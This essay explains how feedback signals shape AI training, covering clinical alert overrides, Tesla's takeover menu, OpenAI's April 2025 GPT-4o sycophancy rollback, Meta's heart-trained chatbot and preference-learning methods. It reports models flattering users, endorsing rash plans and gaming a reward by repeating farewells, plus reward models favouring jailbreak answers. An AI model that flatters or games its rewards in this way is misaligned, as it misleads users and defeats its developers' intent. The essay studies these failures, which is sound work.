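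Slight and colleagues (2013) checked clinicians' reasons against patient records in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary care in the United States. From 24,849 drug interaction alerts, they identified the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often and reviewed eight overrides from each, 496 in all. They judged 68% of the overrides appropriate. In 121 of the appropriate overrides, the clinician had promised to monitor the patient as recommended, but the records showed that monitoring took place in only 43 (36%). In another 78 of the 496 overrides, clinicians reported that the patient had already taken the two drugs together, but the reviewers found no evidence of it.

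Some of these reasons were true when the clinicians gave them. A doctor may intend to monitor a patient and forget, or do it and not write it down, and patients take drugs that their records don't mention. The study also chose the clinicians who overrode most often, and they may be the most careless about the reasons they give. Still, anyone who took "will monitor" as a record of what happened next would have been wrong about most of these patients.

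Asking people to type their reasons doesn't guarantee better ones, because a designer can make a response compulsory but can't make people put a reason in it. In *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, Grizzle and colleagues (2007) examined 291,890 overrides from six medical centres for US veterans. The software required a reason for overriding a critical alert, yet 53% of the responses to those alerts gave no real reason, much like an empty voice note. Only 20% contained anything that would help a pharmacist judge the risk to the patient.

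Longer lists have problems too. In *Structured Override Reasons for Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Electronic Health Records*, Wright and colleagues (2019) collected the override reasons available at ten US sites and found 177 different ones. The shortest list had three reasons and the longest had 100, and many sites included reasons unrelated to drug interactions. The researchers sorted the reasons into 12 categories, three of which accounted for 78% of all overrides: the clinician would monitor the patient or take precautions, the interaction was not clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk. Those may really be the usual reasons, but they would also justify almost any override, so a clinician in a hurry could choose one without reading the rest of the list.

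### What menus do well

A menu is quick, which matters a lot to a driver in traffic. One tap takes less thought than a sentence, and a driver who dislikes talking to her car may answer a menu even if she would never record a note. Before April, if a driver ignored the prompt, Tesla got no reason for the takeover. The menu gets some response from nearly everyone, but a blank can be better than a false label because a learning system can leave blanks out.

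A list can also help by reminding people of answers they would otherwise leave out. In a second experiment, Schuman and Scott asked which events or changes of the past fifty years were especially important. About 1% of those answering freely named the invention of the computer, compared with about 30% of those who saw it on a list. Most of the people who picked it from the list probably weren't choosing at random, but without the list they may not have thought an invention was the kind of answer the interviewer wanted. Similarly, a driver who has grown used to FSD's late lane changes might never complain about them aloud, but might tap "Discomfort" when she sees the word.

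Tesla has nearly half a million FSD subscribers, and a tally of four labels is also easier to read than hundreds of thousands of recordings. This advantage has shrunk now that language models can transcribe and sort speech, but the sorting still depends on how the model interprets each recording, while taps can be counted without interpretation.

The strongest argument for menus is that they allow comparison over time, even when many tags are false. In the invented example, if an update halves the real critical takeovers from 100 to 50 while the stray taps stay at 100, the "Critical" count falls from 200 to 150. Engineers would still see an improvement, though of 25% rather than the true 50%. The comparison works only while the menu and drivers' habits stay the same. Tesla changed the options or the panel at least twice in the first two weeks, and a driver who learns a new way to clear the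 prompt changes the counts even if the car drives the same.

Fitting the options to the situation may help more than lengthening the list. Dekarske and colleagues (2015), in *Increased Appropriateness of Customized Alert Acknowledgement Reasons*, had 22 clinicians use both a general list of override reasons and lists tailored to the type of alert, such as an allergy or a dose. Over 1,829 alerts, the clinicians' reasons suited the alert significantly more often when the list was tailored. In a car park, a Tesla could likewise replace "Critical" and "Navigation" with "too close to other cars" and "too far from the door", which would cover one of the Teslarati reporter's reasons. An owner in cybergriz's thread has to deal with the prompt twice on every outing because he likes to choose his own space. He would prefer that Tesla not ask at all within 100 yards of the destination.

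## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 that testers felt was "slightly off"

Tesla's menu at least separates danger from preference, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons record only whether a user liked an answer. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o trained partly on these ratings. The model showed so much *sycophancy*, or excessive agreement and flattery, that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Some of OpenAI's testers had sensed a problem before the launch.

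According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem dated 2 May, the release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The new model had praised people too much and encouraged their anger, doubts and rash plans. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that when a user asked as a joke about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential".

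OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to ChatGPT's memory of users and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably made the shift towards sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

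### What a thumb merges

Suppose a woman shows ChatGPT her business plan and asks whether the sums are right. She might press the thumbs-up because the reply found a mistake, because it was friendly or because it called her plan brilliant. All three reasons produce the same thumbs-up, which carries at most one bit of information.

These reasons can conflict. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training models to sound warmer raised their error rate by 7.6 percentage points on the original questions and by 11 points when the user also stated a belief.

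A chatbot can learn flattery even from users who dislike it. Suppose users are right in 80% of the claims they make, the chatbot agrees with half of all claims at random, and users press the thumbs-up only for accurate replies. Agreement then gets a thumbs-up 80% of the time and disagreement 20%. A reward model that can't check the claims will score agreement higher than disagreement, and the chatbot will learn to agree with false claims too.

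Data from real people are consistent with this. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how agreeable the responses were in three public datasets of human comparisons. The preferred response was the more agreeable of the two only slightly more often than it was the less agreeable, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and ties were the most common result. Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that annotators don't generally prefer flattery, but that a dataset full of valid claims may still teach a model to link agreement with reward.

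The datasets differed sharply on moral claims that the researchers' grader judged invalid. The gap in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, but −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The preference for agreement therefore depends partly on whom developers ask and how they ask them.

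ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the person who wrote the prompt. If she holds a false belief, she may honestly judge a reply that agrees with it to be accurate. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, therefore conjecture that training on such ratings produces more sycophancy than training on ratings from independent people. They didn't test this. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025), an account of the incident, quotes a similar suggestion from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI.

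### What happened when Meta trained on hearts

OpenAI has published few details of its thumbs reward, but Meta has described a similar experiment. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a reward model trained to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would add a heart to a reply. Only about one reply in a thousand received a heart, so learning whether a given reply got one provides about 0.01 bits of information on average.

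They then trained three versions of a chat model. In all three, the rewards for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test, the version with the highest weight on hearts received 28% more hearts than the version with none. Its tone was bubblier, and its helpfulness score was 16% lower.

The model also said goodbye too often. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the model said goodbye turn after turn. Users often give a heart to close a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The reward model was given the farewell but not the reason for the heart, which was the whole conversation before the farewell.

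### How small changes add up

Shapira and colleagues also work out how a difference in reward changes a model's behaviour. In their idealised version of training, replies become exponentially more likely as their reward rises. If all flattering replies earn one reward and all candid replies another, then

odds of flattery after training = odds before × exp(s × (reward for flattery − reward for candour))

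where s measures how hard training pushes. Suppose a model flatters 20% of the time before this training, which is odds of 1 to 4, and s is 10. If the main reward puts candour ahead by 0.3, training cuts flattery to about 1%. Now suppose a developer makes three changes that each shift the gap by 0.12 towards flattery. One change alone leaves flattery at 4% and two leave it at 12%, but with all three it reaches 31%. A developer who tested each change separately would see a model that flattered much less than before training, and could reasonably approve all of them.

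The numbers are invented, but real reward models do sometimes favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one, and had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On 30–40% of the prompts, public reward models scored the agreeing replies higher on average. When the researchers had a model write several replies and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

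Flattery is also easy to produce, since a model can add praise to any reply but can't always find the mistake in a business plan. Lambert argues that reinforcement learning with several rewards will always optimize the simplest one, and suspects that the thumbs reward was too easy to exploit.

### How much was the thumbs' fault?

OpenAI's post-mortem gives no results for the April update without the thumbs reward, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the damage the reward caused. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams investigating the update found a clear cause, too much weight on the exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI describes the cause more cautiously and adds that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse. Similarly, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement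 by about 7 percentage points.

Sycophancy can also begin earlier in training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured it at each stage in three open models. Once the models had learned to imitate example answers, they already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

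These results don't rule out the thumbs ratings as a cause, because Yang and colleagues didn't study them and a tendency from early training wouldn't explain a sudden change between two versions of one product. They do suggest that plenty of sycophancy would remain without the ratings. The version OpenAI restored suggests the same. It dated from March, before OpenAI added the reward based on thumbs ratings, yet it was one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained were too sycophantic.

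### A launch review with no test for flattery

The launch review gave OpenAI a second chance to catch the problem. Staff ran the model on fixed sets of test prompts and checked its safety, and expert testers talked to it. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users on the old one.

The fixed tests generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. But OpenAI's A/B tests relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them. Meta's most heavily weighted version would have passed such a test easily, even with its goodbyes. The good result was therefore weak evidence that the training had been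 a good idea.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guidelines for model behaviour, already discouraged sycophancy, but no test in the review measured it. The only warning came from some of the expert testers, who said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed this against the quantitative results and launched the update.

### Unable to explain, or unable to stop the launch?

The testers may have been unable to express their reason. OpenAI's post-mortem suggests this, saying that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. If so, they resembled the user in *Feedback by Design* who knew what he wanted but couldn't phrase it. A test for sycophancy, or just the word on a checklist, might have helped them recognise what was bothering them.

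Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a different account. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, including a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, who told them that the team had said the new version felt off. They write that the model was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, which would mean that at least some of the staff had a name for the problem.

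Both accounts may be accurate. The article places the Slack channel before the launch decision but gives no date for it, and people could have discussed sycophancy there without recording it in the formal test results. Each account also has a weakness, since OpenAI was explaining its own mistake and the reporters relied partly on anonymous employees looking back after the update had failed.

But even by OpenAI's account, the warning reached the people making the decision. They considered holding back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers" and decided against it. A warning that named the fault, or even a test that measured it, might not have changed this. OpenAI already had tests for hallucination (invented facts) and some for deception, but it had used them mostly to track progress, not to block a launch.

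The evidence favours the second reading, that staff expressed the concern but decision-makers gave it too little weight. The first reading probably holds for some of the testers, and the two are connected because a concern without a number was easier to overrule. It is still unknown whether the decision-makers heard "sycophancy" or only "slightly off".

Their choice had some justification. Lambert points out that new models often seem odd in ways that are hard to pin down, and that researchers are used to trusting what they can measure. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers had doubts about updates that turned out well. If they had doubts about most of them, one more vague complaint was poor evidence of a problem. But even a vague complaint can be a reason to investigate. A few dozen conversations in which users proposed bad ideas would have been an easy way to find out what the testers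 had noticed.

Within a weekend, users had posted complaints in their own words, some including the absurd replies. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could not have conveyed the complaints or the replies, and a satisfied majority in the A/B test could easily have hidden the people who hated the new personality.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add tests for sycophancy and let some volunteers try new versions early. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had said in its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would heavily weight users' long-term satisfaction.

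That would help with flattery that people enjoy at first and later find tiresome, but the result depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. If OpenAI counts how often people come back, the April update did well by that measure too. Meta chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active a week later.

By August, OpenAI was measuring the sycophancy that testers had sensed. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model. In early live tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI doesn't say whether it used the same grader for training and testing. If it did, some of the improvement on the fixed set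 may reflect sycophancy that the grader failed to detect. OpenAI also continued to use feedback from users to train the part of GPT-5 that chooses which model answers a question.

A separate score measures flattery apart from correctness and charm. Shapira and colleagues show mathematically that penalizing agreement with false beliefs can stop training from increasing it, with the least possible change to everything else the model learns. In the example above, a penalty of 0.06 would bring flattery down from 31% to 20%. But the penalty needs a reliable detector, and agreement counts as sycophancy only when the user is wrong or needs to hear a doubt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore have their grader judge the user's claim as well as the reply. The grader matched the majority view of three human raters on 92% of 299 examples.

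*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes another test, the ELEPHANT benchmark, which presents the same moral conflict from each side in turn, so no one has to decide which side is right. Eleven models affirmed whichever side the user took in 48% of cases.

An average can hide the conversations where flattery matters most. In a 2026 analysis that Willison quotes on his weblog, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked its model Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

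Some users disliked the less flattering GPT-5 and called it colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A user who calls the new model cold may miss the earlier model's kindness or its flattery, and OpenAI could not tell which from a thumbs-down.

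## Comparisons of chatbot answers, where one choice can have many reasons

Developers learn more from a comparison than from a thumbs-down, because they can see which answer the person liked better, but they still can't see why. Suppose raters compare three chatbot answers about how to replace a kitchen tap. Answer A is the shortest but never says to turn off the water. Answer B is longer and says so at the start. Answer C is the longest and says so only at the end. Raters who want a short answer rank them A, B, C. Raters who are worried about flooding the kitchen rank them B, C, A.

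### How one reward absorbs two reasons

If 60% of raters want a short answer and 40% want the warning, A beats B in 60% of comparisons and C in 60%. B beats C every time because both groups prefer B to C. Developers usually fit a reward model to such results with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards.

The formula gives each answer a single reward, as if all raters shared one standard and sometimes made mistakes. No set of rewards fits these results. If people slightly prefer A to B and always prefer B to C, the formula implies that they almost always prefer A to C, but only 60% do.

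Training therefore settles on a compromise. It raises an answer's reward when the formula predicts too few wins for that answer, and lowers it when the formula predicts too many. It stops when each answer's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its real ones:

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
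| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

The answer with the highest total gets the highest reward, so B ranks first although 60% of raters prefer A to B. The fitted formula predicts that 58% prefer B to A.

Voting theorists call this total a Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by Borda count when the data has *hidden context*, meaning anything that affected a person's judgment but is absent from the training data. The paper averages the win rates instead of adding them, which gives the same order. In the tap example, the hidden context is each rater's reason. Hidden context could also be who the rater is, the day of the week or a lapse of attention.

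The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair compared equally often, and a reward model that can give any answer any reward. Real datasets usually have two to four answers to each prompt, and the reward model has to generalise from one prompt to another, so the learned rewards probably match the Borda count less closely in practice. But in a small simulation, they matched it closely.

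B may be a reasonable winner, since nobody ranks it last and many people would call it a good compromise. But B wins only because the raters also ranked C, an answer that nobody puts first. If they had compared only A and B, A would have won by 0.6 to 0.4. The raters who want a short answer could also make A win if they all falsely ranked C above B. A would then score 1.2, C 1.0 and B 0.8. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count gives raters this incentive to misreport their preferences.

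Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these users are 80% of the total, and a mention of the grants is worth −1 point to each of them and 20 points to each of the others. The average value of a mention is then 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points. But answers that mention the grants still lose 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave them out.

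If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, the rewards usually rank the answers correctly. In general, though, no method can recover the average value of each answer from comparisons alone, no matter how many there are. Numerical ratings could do better in principle, because students who need the grants could give a much higher score to an answer that mentions them.

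### Giving each answer a range of rewards

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible rewards. In one version, the reward model predicts an average reward μ and a spread σ for each answer, and the chance that A beats B becomes

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

Φ converts the result to a probability using the normal (bell-shaped) curve, so 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes about 84%. Answer A in the tap example would get a wide spread because raters split 60–40 over it whichever answer it is compared with. In another version, the model assigns a probability to each value in a fixed list of rewards, so it can represent two groups of raters with nobody in between.

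The researchers tested both versions on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. In half of it, raters had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. When developers mix the halves without marking them, the instruction each rater followed becomes hidden context.

The researchers then used *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They paired a harmful answer with a safe one for each jailbreak and counted how often a reward model scored the harmful answer higher. They also checked how often the model's scores matched raters' judgments of which answer to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

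| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional with a list of values, both halves | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same model, scored cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Cautious scoring means judging each answer by a reward near the bottom of its range, with only 1% of the range below it. When the distributional model used average rewards instead, it preferred harmful answers more often than the standard model did. Cautious scoring also helped the version with an average and a spread, but less, reducing how often it preferred harmful answers from 30.5% to 20.3%. These figures measure how reward models rank answers, not how a chatbot trained with those models would behave.

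The method can also reveal that something is missing from the data, by estimating how much of the variation in reward comes from the answers rather than from hidden context. With the list of values, that share was 0.63 for the helpfulness half, 0.53 for the harmlessness half and 0.41 for the two combined.

A developer who saw the drop to 0.41 would know that raters were applying different standards, but not what the standards were. Being cautious also has a drawback, because it means penalizing anything that raters disagree about. This makes sense for answers that are both helpful and harmful, but it could also keep a chatbot from mentioning Pell Grants.

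### Looking for reasons in the answers

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use a three-step method to try to work out from the answers themselves what people were choosing between.

They first convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's list from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to describe these differences with 32 features, using only about four for a typical pair. Its input doesn't include which answer people chose.

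Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the answers differ, such as "uses emojis". Another language model applies the description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgements agree with the feature's values more than chance would explain.

In the last step, they calculate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for the answers' lengths.

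The first two steps identify a dataset's *measurable preferences*, the differences between paired answers that people could have based a choice on. The last step identifies *expressed preferences*, the differences that predict what people chose.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets:

- LMArena, the public voting site also called Chatbot Arena
- Community Alignment, with raters from five countries
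- HH-RLHF
- PRISM, a set of conversations about values and controversies
- Reddit comments, with users' votes as the choices
- PKU-SafeRLHF, which concerns safety
- the mixture of data used for the Tulu 3 models

The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, because embeddings are unlikely to record whether an answer is right. On average, the features achieved 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing when predicting people's choices. The figure was 93% on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, so on some datasets the features still don't describe most of what drives people's choices.

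In HH-RLHF, giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question raised an answer's chance of winning by 7 percentage points. The employee with two contracts wanted her chatbot to ask such a question, which would probably have done badly in that dataset.

Other preferences changed from one dataset to the next. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Developers often combine such datasets to train one model. If they don't record the source of each comparison, it becomes hidden context.

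A feature can predict raters' choices without being the reason for them. In Community Alignment, an emphasis on environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. Indifference to the environment may not explain this, since 75% of the raters described their politics as left-leaning or centrist. Some of these answers probably lost because they brought up sustainability when it was beside the point. When a beginner asked for help building a website, for example, one answer explained how to plan the site and the other opened with the environmental impact of an online presence. The rater chose the first. A reward model could learn from many such choices to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

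### When both answers are alike

A comparison cannot capture a rater's reason if both answers are the same in that respect. If all three tap answers had opened with the warning, the raters who cared about it could not have expressed that preference, and the data would have shown only what people thought about length. Collecting more comparisons of the same answers would not have helped. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compare this to offering someone an apple or a banana when they really want a mamey, a tropical fruit.

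The researchers tested how often this happens with people's values by asking about 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers to everyday prompts. They had selected the answers to reflect different values, such as traditional versus secular values, and economic and physical security versus self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, whose answers in English leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

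Developers usually produce answers for comparison by asking a model the same question several times, with some randomness in its word choice. On average, only 15% of these sets of four answers included one with traditional values, and 30% included one that emphasised security. Someone who told a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss" and wanted religious comfort would often have had no such answer to pick. Increasing the randomness did not reliably help, because it varied the wording more than the values.

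Zhang and colleagues raised the two figures substantially, to 60% and 53%, simply by asking a model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values. They also tested four common ways of steering or training a model towards particular values. All four worked poorly with ordinary sets of answers, even when the answers came from 21 different models, and worked better with varied answers from a single model.

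The features that Movva and colleagues found show the same contrast. Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to talk to a chatbot about something that reflected their values. In PRISM, where different models answered independently, the paired answers differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the topic at all. In Community Alignment, which used the prompt for diverse values, they differed more in substance, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options. However, a model told to represent diverse values may bring up the environment when asked about websites, and raters then reject the answer as irrelevant.

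The first two steps of the method don't use people's choices, so developers can check which preferences a dataset can measure before paying anyone to compare answers. But the resulting list includes only differences that are present in the answers. If no answer asks which contract the employee means, that behavior won't be on the list, and developers will have to notice on their own that it's missing.

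### Comparing features with written explanations

Raters wrote explanations for 44% of the choices in Community Alignment, so researchers can compare the features with the reasons people gave. For 5,000 choices, Movva and colleagues had a language model judge whether the explanation mentioned any of the pair's four active features. The model found a match for 60.4% of the explanations, compared with 33.3% when the researchers substituted four random features that were not active in the pair.

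The gap is good evidence that the features capture some of the raters' reasons, since the autoencoder never saw the explanations. But a match is weaker evidence than it may seem because, judging by the 33.3%, many explanations seem general enough to fit a feature by chance. The language model also ignored direction, so an explanation that praised an answer for discussing AI would count as a match for the feature "does not discuss AI".

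A non-match is harder to interpret. One rater asked for a plot outline with a 20-minute running time and chose the answer that was "the most structured". The strongest feature in that pair was a focus on time, so the language model recorded no match. The focus on time may have been a side effect of the structure, because an outline that allots minutes to each part of the plot will mention many times. Or the timings may have influenced the rater, who left them out of a short explanation or didn't realise they had mattered. In other cases, the rater's reason may be real and clearly stated but missing from the 32 features. A developer who sees only "no match" cannot tell which of these happened.

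The features can still be useful even if they don't explain people's reasons exactly. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, more than any other feature. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs where this feature was strongest, they found that most of the refusals were appropriate and that voters had chosen answers with toxic or sexual content.

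They reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 pairs with the strongest values and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would score 25%. Its accuracy on other subjects did not change significantly.

This made the reward model safer by overruling the voters without finding out why they had voted as they did. Some presumably wanted the harmful content. Others may have disliked being lectured, or wanted to see which chatbot would comply. A developer can reasonably overrule all of them when the request is harmful, but a refusal without a lecture might have satisfied some of them.

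Features can also make a little of the hidden context usable by a model. Most raters in Community Alignment preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Movva and colleagues predicted choices slightly better when they learned this one preference separately for each rater, and the improvement grew as they used more of each rater's conversations.

### What separate ratings add

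Developers can have people rate several qualities of each answer instead of inferring their reasons afterwards. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) shows that a single score can hide factual errors. One group of crowdworkers scored answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important. Another group checked the same answers for ten kinds of error, such as repetition, irrelevance and false statements. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's request lowered it much less, so training a model only on the overall scores would do little to reduce them.

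However, asking about each kind of error separately doesn't guarantee that people will judge each one independently. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that the same model had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant, but they should have been no more likely than the model's other answers to contain false statements or contradict themselves. Crowdworkers still reported more of both errors in them. The researchers suspect that people quickly decided an answer was bad and then found faults to match.

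Tone distorted the ratings too. The researchers had models write some answers confidently and others cautiously, then carefully checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in confident answers. A rating for accuracy can therefore partly measure tone, and a developer who trusted it would reward confidence by mistake. Overall scores also correlated with how assertive an answer sounded, at 0.68. Good answers may just sound more assertive, but a model trained on the scores could still learn the tone.

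Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people about the same qualities at three points. Before using the chatbots, participants rated how important it was that a model be factual, fluent, creative, safe and so on. After each conversation, they rated how well their favourite opening answer had done on each quality, and then how much each quality had mattered to their choice. They could mark a quality as not applicable.

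After the conversation, people's ratings of what was good about an answer correlated strongly with their ratings of why they had chosen it, for every quality except safety. The second question therefore added little to the first. Both ratings correlated at most weakly with what people had called important beforehand. The topic of the conversation or the answers available may explain part of this, because someone who cares about creativity has little use for it when asking about tax. Even so, the opening survey would have been a poor guide for a developer trying to learn why people made particular choices.

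The survey also had a box marked "Other", where 332 of the 1,500 participants, about a fifth, added something to the designers' list. After each conversation, participants described in their own words what was good, bad or missing, using 29 words on average. Someone could write that the chatbot should have asked a question first, even if none of its answers did. But the comment covers the whole conversation, so a developer has to work out which choice it explains.

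Training a reward model on more kinds of scores doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters scored answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then chose between two answers and justified the choice. A reward model trained on all five scores reached 92.4% on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, while one trained on helpfulness alone reached 93.0%.

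The other four scores may still be worth collecting, because the benchmark tests only whether a model picks the right answer, not whether it does so for the right reason. With five scores, a developer can at least see whether a poor answer was wrong or just hard to follow. The ratings also missed some of what people cared about, since raters still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases where two answers had the same helpfulness score.

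To get cleaner data, Wang and colleagues discarded the 10% of comparisons on which raters disagreed most. They also left out of training the 22% of the remainder in which the choices roughly cancelled out. Agreement between raters rose from 0.489 to 0.878, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of the discarded disagreement was surely carelessness, but some of it probably came from people with different reasons. If two of three raters slightly preferred the short tap answer and the third slightly preferred the one with the warning, this procedure would exclude the comparison. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor dataset, whose 40,476 comparisons are filtered in a similar way. Every rater also gives a reason of one or two sentences, which could help to separate careless raters from those who disagree.

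Some developers now have a language model supply the reasons. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a model labels each preference pair with the type of task, how objective and how controversial it is, the qualities a good answer should have, and a guideline for judging it. People who checked 500 of these labels agreed with more than 90% of the task types and 87.4% of the judgements about objectivity. They rated the qualities and guidelines above 4 out of 5.

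*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) describes a more direct method. GPT-4o reads a question, two answers and the user's choice, then suggests the reason for that choice. It produced 4,469 preferences from 18,319 choices.

Labels written for each pair can be much more specific than five fixed dimensions, but they may give a plausible reason that isn't the person's own. If someone picks tap answer B because its layout is clearer, a language model could reasonably attribute the choice to the warning about the water, and a person checking the label would probably agree.

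### Asking people which features mattered

Asking people why they made a choice avoids some of this guesswork. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) give the example of a chef who wants a mushroom that tastes good and a collector who wants one that looks exotic. Both could choose the same mushroom for different reasons.

In their system, a person chooses which of two mushrooms she prefers, then which mushroom's colour she prefers, which one's size, and so on. She also describes in her own words which features mattered. The system treats any feature she leaves out as irrelevant to that choice. If she mentions only two of six features, such as colour and shape, it can swap the other four between the mushrooms in any combination and treat her choice as unchanged. Each of those four features can be swapped or left alone, so one choice becomes up to 2⁴ = 16 training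 pairs.

The reward model learns from choices between whole mushrooms and choices between features, using the Bradley–Terry formula for both. It assumes that a mushroom's reward is the weighted sum of its features' rewards.

In simulations with perfectly consistent answers, this method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than were needed with ordinary comparisons alone. It also did better than using only the questions about features or only the swaps. The advantage was largest when just one of the six features mattered, because the system could rule out the other five. The method also beat ordinary comparisons on a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 had to extract the relevant features from real people's descriptions of their preferences.

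Peng and colleagues then tested it with 36 people, 12 for each type of question. The full method again learned the most accurate rewards. But the researchers gave participants scoring rules to follow, so everyone had a definite reason that matched the listed features.

People who answered the questions about features took longer than those who only chose between mushrooms, and reported more difficulty and frustration. People who also described what mattered showed no significant increase in any of these. That is surprising, because they answered the same questions and then wrote a description. With only 12 people in each group, the difference may be due to chance.

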